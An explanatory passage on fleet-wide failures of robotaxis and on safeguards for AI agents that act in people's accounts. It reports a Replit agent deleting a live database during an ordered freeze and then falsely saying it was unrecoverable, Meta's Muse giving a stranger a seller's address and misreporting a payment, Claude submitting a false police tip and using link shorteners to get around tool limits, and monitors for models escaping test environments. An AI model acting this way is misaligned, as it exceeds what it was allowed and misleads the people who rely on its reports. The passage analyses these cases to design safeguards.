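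NHTSA's statement shows that the incidents continued after the update, so the update did not fully solve the problem. Waymo's reply is compatible with this, since the later incidents could have happened between November and March. But citations cover only the violations that somebody detected and penalised, and schools were closed for part of the time since March.

### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

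Another shared fault appeared on freeways in 2026. On 11 April, one of Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix, Arizona, and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to such closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

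Several cars made the same mistake on a single day. When one human driver enters a closed lane by mistake, the next may well notice the cones, but cars with identical software are likely to repeat the error until someone changes the software, updates the map or takes the cars off the road.

Waymo's April measures did not prevent the events in May. The Phoenix cars had entered zones planned in advance, which a company can mark on a map. In the Bay Area, the cars had to interpret the cones correctly and give them enough weight.

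Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. The restriction did not affect its service on other streets, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

Waymo's software update improves recognition of construction zones and gives them higher priority. As a precaution, it slows a car that detects it may be in one. Waymo also gave remote workers more ways to help a car that enters a freeway construction zone. If one closure traps many cars, though, they will all need those workers at the same time.

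### What injury rates leave out

Waymo's safety record looks very good by the usual measure, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. In late 2025 the company reported 91% fewer such crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any injury, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

A difference that large should matter a lot. If human drivers had 100 serious crashes over some distance, the robotaxis would have six, and a shared fault would have to cause 94 more to cancel the benefit. The school-bus and construction-zone faults caused far fewer than that.

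But these miles are much better evidence about common situations than about rare ones that affect the whole fleet. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, so 220 million miles is only about a year's driving at that rate. In the San Francisco power cut, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals, but the remote workers went through only one city-wide outage.

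Suppose a fleet has operated for five years without a shared failure that injured many people. If such failures happened once every 20 months on average, the fleet would still have a 5% chance of going five years without one. The record therefore can't rule out a rate that most people would find unacceptable, however many miles the cars drove.

Past performance may also be a poor guide to how a larger fleet would perform. Waymo's confirmation requests worked in smaller outages but overwhelmed its staff in a large one. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 cars. If nothing else changed, five times as many cars would send five times as many requests in a similar emergency.

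Crash rates also miss harm that doesn't involve a collision. The patient whose ambulance lost 40 minutes would not appear in them, even if the delay made the patient's condition worse. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds no injuries to the count, and its miles slightly lower the injury rate. A parent in Austin would learn more from the number of violations per thousand stopped buses the cars encountered.

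For power cuts and similar emergencies, a city needs to know how many cars stopped at once, how long they blocked the road and how long the slowest response took. San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic in December 2025, and the company declined to tell them.

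## From 2025: agents acting in accounts, workplaces and clinics

In most of the experiments on teams of agents, an error produced a wrong answer, which somebody could still notice before acting on it. From 2025, companies increasingly let agents act as well. An agent with access to a person's accounts can send messages, buy things, delete records and submit forms, so its mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. Because the agent acts in that person's name, whoever receives the message or payment has little reason to doubt that the person meant it.

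Two products brought such agents to the general public in September 2026. Meta's Muse can browse shops, choose a product and pay for it (Sataua, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, 2026). People had downloaded it 3 million times by the end of the month, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). OpenAI's Dots take on standing assignments, such as watching for a rise in an internet bill, and keep working after the user closes the app. On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its most expensive personal plan to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide.

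OpenAI's Dots agents can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they will soon have their own email addresses. The user has to approve some actions, including purchases. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

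### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. On the ninth day it deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr, Lemkin's community for people who run software businesses, published an account of what went wrong.

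Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries came back empty, and it ran destructive commands in response. These reached the live records because the app used one database for both testing and real data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent then wrote, falsely, that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it by hand. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the false answer.

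Nobody has established why the agent reacted to empty results by deleting data. Fortune (2025) repeats the agent's explanation that it had panicked. But a language model generates an explanation of its behaviour in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can be as wrong as the agent's claim about the backups. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, attributes the deletion to a maintenance task that the agent had invented.

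The freeze existed only in the agent's instructions, and no software check blocked the command. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent limited to the development database by default. He also announced better tools for restoring data and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr thought separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

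The separation between the development and live databases still has a gap. According to Replit's documentation, publishing an app also applies structural changes in the development database to the live one, including deleted tables. If an agent deletes a table during development and the user publishes without noticing, the live table would presumably be deleted too.

### A keyboard sale in Toronto

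In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, with an asking price of 15 Canadian dollars. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer named Usman, sent him Robb's home address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard that evening. Robb didn't know about the arrangement and was out. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there, Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Usman left after about 20 minutes.

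Robb says he had entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he had switched on a standing permission to answer Marketplace messages and expected Muse to ask for his approval again before anyone visited. On that account, the first error was to treat permission to reply as permission to agree to anything in a reply. Answering "yes, it's still available" carries almost no risk, but giving a stranger someone's home address can't be undone.

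Meta might dispute this, since one of its staff, David Singleton, said that Muse had generally followed direct instructions in similar cases and had asked for permission when necessary. When Sood (2026) wrote *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Meta was still investigating and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Either way, the system lacked a check that would have alerted Robb to the visit beforehand.

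Robb then told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without his confirmation. Like Lemkin's freeze, this was an instruction that the agent had to interpret. A setting that kept the address out of every message until Robb released it would be more reliable, because it wouldn't depend on that interpretation.

Usman thought throughout that he was writing to Robb. About an hour after he left, he received an apology for the missed meeting, and accounts differ on who wrote it. 华尔街见闻's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, a Chinese account based on the screenshots, attributes it to Robb. Bot Mutiny reports that Robb sent his first message 24 hours later, so Muse must have written it.

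### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. The model filled in and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a murder.

The first error may have been in the assignment. Submitting a tip is the obvious thing to do on a page that collects tips, so an agent told to carry out typical tasks on real websites was likely to do something like this eventually. No barrier kept the practice from affecting the real world. Anthropic could have used copies of the pages or a browser that blocked the final click.

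Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time on it, and a victim's family might have heard about a false lead. The only check that worked belonged to the police, who didn't know an AI agent was involved. CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that they learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them. That was 81 days after the model submitted it.

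Anthropic responded by changing its training and, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Only the second measure works regardless of what a model does, but it makes the tests somewhat less realistic, since a copied website may not behave exactly like the original.

### One false alarm, many automatic actions

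Each of these cases involved a single agent. When agents act on one another's output, one error can set off many actions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, drew on more than 100 experts for its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), which includes such cascades.

Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work on the list, gives the example of a team of agents that defends a computer network. A detection agent mistakes ordinary traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert as authoritative and automatically shut down services and isolate parts of the network, causing the outage that the team was supposed to prevent.

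OWASP's list is mainly about attackers, and someone could plant such an alert deliberately. But the same harm could follow if the detection agent simply made a mistake. Designers can limit the damage in many ways without knowing which happened.

Suppose the agents can disconnect computers on a hospital's network. If they disconnect the server that holds patient records, a nurse may be unable to check whether a patient is allergic to a drug. The designers have several ways to keep the false alarm from leading to this harm.

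### Narrow permissions

The detection agent only needs to read network traffic, so it should have no power to disconnect anything. The response agent could have permission to isolate office laptops but not the records server. Software outside the agents has to enforce these limits, for example by refusing a command to isolate the server, because an agent could ignore an instruction not to touch it, as happened with Lemkin's freeze.

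Permissions can also spread from one agent to another. Sotiropoulos describes a coding agent that holds a powerful access token (a kind of digital key) for a company's code. The token passes to a less trusted agent during a hand-off, and an attacker asks that agent to make private code public. A token that works only for one task and then expires would limit this risk.

An agent with narrow permissions can still do harm within them. If the response agent may isolate laptops, it can isolate one that a surgeon is using. Agents can also find routes that the designers overlooked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The limit seems to have applied to the address that Claude supplied, but any harm would come from the page it reached.

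### Checks where work changes hands

Before the response agent acts, a separate program could require the alert to include the original traffic records, then compare those records with a second source, such as reports from the computers supposedly under attack.

Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026) describes a journalist who asked Meta's agent Muse to book two nights at a hotel in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, although the money had been taken. It made two bookings for the same stay, and hotel staff cancelled one to spare the journalist another $408 plus tax. The page is an automatic summary of a report in The Information, and nobody checked the summary before publication, so the details may be wrong. The problem is an old one in software, though. A program that isn't sure whether a payment went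 through should ask the payment company before trying again, and should attach the same reference number to both attempts so that the company can reject the duplicate.

Checking each agent in isolation doesn't test these hand-offs. Reid and colleagues, whose guidance the Australian government supported, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. They recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the possible consequences. For the first month, for example, the hospital could let the agents recommend disconnections but not carry them out.

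### Spending and rate limits

A rate limit reduces the damage while nobody has noticed the problem. Suppose the response agent can disconnect 20 computers a minute and staff need 15 minutes to notice that the alarm is false. Without a limit, it disconnects

20 × 15 = 300 computers.

With a limit of ten an hour, it disconnects ten computers. But in a real attack, the same limit would leave most of the infected computers connected. The hospital could set a higher limit for computers that no patient depends on.

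Rate limits do little to prevent harm that a single action can cause. Deleting Lemkin's database took one command, and sending out Robb's address took one message. A spending limit wouldn't have helped Robb either, because the sale was worth 15 dollars.

### Automatic halts

A halt stops the whole task when a monitor detects a warning sign. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for its test environments. A classifier checks whether a model is trying to break out of the environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If it detects either, the system blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

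A monitor that reads the record after each action can be too late to prevent harm. It might have stopped Replit's agent from making further changes, but the agent would already have deleted the database. A classifier can also miss harmful actions, or block legitimate work so often that employees turn it off.

Halting an agent partway through a task can cause harm, just as stopping a robotaxi where it is can. Suppose a clinic's agent is replacing one blood-pressure drug with another, and a monitor halts it after it cancels the old prescription but before it issues the new one. The patient is left with neither. The designers should either make the two steps a single action that succeeds or fails as a whole, or have the system restore the old prescription when the agent is halted.

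### Actions that can be undone

Designers can easily make many digital actions reversible. A deleted file can stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, and an email can be held for ten minutes before it is sent. Other actions can't be undone because they affect something outside the computer or what somebody remembers. Usman would still have known Robb's address even if Muse had deleted the message.

An undo function also has to cover whatever the failure damaged. According to Replit's documentation, returning an app to an earlier state doesn't change its database unless the user selects that option, and it never restores the live database, which has a separate procedure. A user who assumed that one button reversed everything would discover the difference while trying to recover data, so a company should practise restoring its data before giving an agent access to it.

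Restoring data can also do damage. If a shop returns to last night's backup, today's orders disappear from its records. Replit therefore makes the user type the word "restore" to confirm. It keeps the replaced data, but users need help from its support staff to get it back. An agent should not be able to delete or restore data on its own.

### Logs that lead back to the source

When an agent does something wrong, investigators need to trace the error back to its source. For the hospital, a useful log would record the traffic the detection agent received, the alert it wrote, which agent read the alert, the permission used for each command, and anyone who approved the command. Investigators could then tell whether the detection agent misread the traffic or a later agent exaggerated a cautious warning. Without the intermediate messages, they would know only that the response agent had disconnected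 the server.

The software around the agent must write the log, so that the agent can't alter it, and must label each message as human or automatic. Such labels would have shown whether the apology to Usman was human or automatic. They could also have warned him earlier if Muse had shown them in the conversation.

Logs can prevent harm only if someone reads them. The false tip sat in the police website's records for almost twelve weeks. Anthropic has since run automated monitors over the transcripts of recent evaluations to look for models that had escaped their test environments. The monitors found faults in how the environments were set up, including some that models had used, but none that had led to a break-in elsewhere.

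### What a medical team leaves out

These limits all concern an agent's actions, but in medicine, failing to act can do more harm. *First, Do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Medical experts had rated more than 4,000 possible steps, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient.

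The worst model's advice risked severe harm in 22% of the cases. Across the models, about 77% of the errors were omissions, such as not ordering a test that the patient needed. The study also tested teams in which one model drafted the advice and others reviewed it. Teams of different models scored on average 8 percentage points higher for safety than single models. This fits the idea that reviewers help most when they don't make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft.

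The test was a simulation that used real cases, and no patient received the advice, so the results can't show how many errors a doctor, pharmacist or patient would have caught. They also don't mean that patients would be safer without AI, since the best models did better on safety than the generalist doctors in the study.

Suppose a clinic uses three AI agents to renew prescriptions. One reads the patient's record, another drafts the renewal and a third checks the dose. A patient takes lithium, which requires regular blood tests, but the first agent leaves the overdue test out of its summary. The second agent then drafts a renewal with the correct drug and dose, and the third approves it. Narrow permissions don't prevent this, because the agents need permission to renew prescriptions. The log doesn't reveal the problem either, because no agent mentioned the test. A fixed rule could catch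 it by blocking lithium renewals unless the laboratory's database contains a recent blood test result.

### Asking a person first

A doctor could also approve each renewal. Many companies rely on this kind of safeguard, and Sotiropoulos recommends approval for each action an agent takes. But he also lists trusting an agent too much as a risk. In his example, an agent says a payment to a supplier is safe because it has verified the company's policy requirements. A false entry in the agent's memory has corrupted that verification, and a finance employee approves a fraudulent payment.

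Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 were harmful. Judging how well human approval works as a safeguard requires knowing what users do when the agent is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer. They showed the radiologists suggestions presented as coming from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

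| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. They might have misjudged some of those images without any suggestion, and they knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Still, these specialists were looking directly at the evidence, and an employee who sees only an agent's summary of an invoice is less able to catch an error.

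Frequent requests add to the problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings in the studies it reviewed. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. But someone who dismisses dozens of useless warnings a day can easily dismiss an important one too.

Designers usually respond by requiring human approval only for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and also warns that people may trust automated systems too readily. Limiting approvals can give supervisors much more time for each one. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and its supervisor spends 20 seconds on each, or about five and a half hours in total. If the supervisor reviews only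 the 50 actions that are irreversible, the same time allows more than six and a half minutes for each, which is long enough to open the original invoice or call the supplier.

This works only if the other 950 actions can be undone and somebody notices in time when one needs undoing. Designers must also sort actions by their consequences. A system that classed every Marketplace reply as harmless, or required approval only for payments, would have sent Robb's address without asking for approval. Sometimes no single step looks serious. Messages accepting a lower price, naming a time and confirming that the seller is at home are each ordinary, but together they bring a family to an empty flat.

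A company can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a request that contains a known error, with a safeguard that stops the action if they approve it. If reviewers miss half of these errors, the company should not rely much on their approval. It could then show them the original evidence before the agent's conclusion, send them fewer requests or replace the review with a fixed rule.

The wording of the request also matters. Robb would have learned little from a request to "manage this sale". If Muse had asked whether to give Usman his address for a visit between eight and ten that evening, Robb could have answered in a few seconds. He knew he would be out, which Muse apparently didn't.
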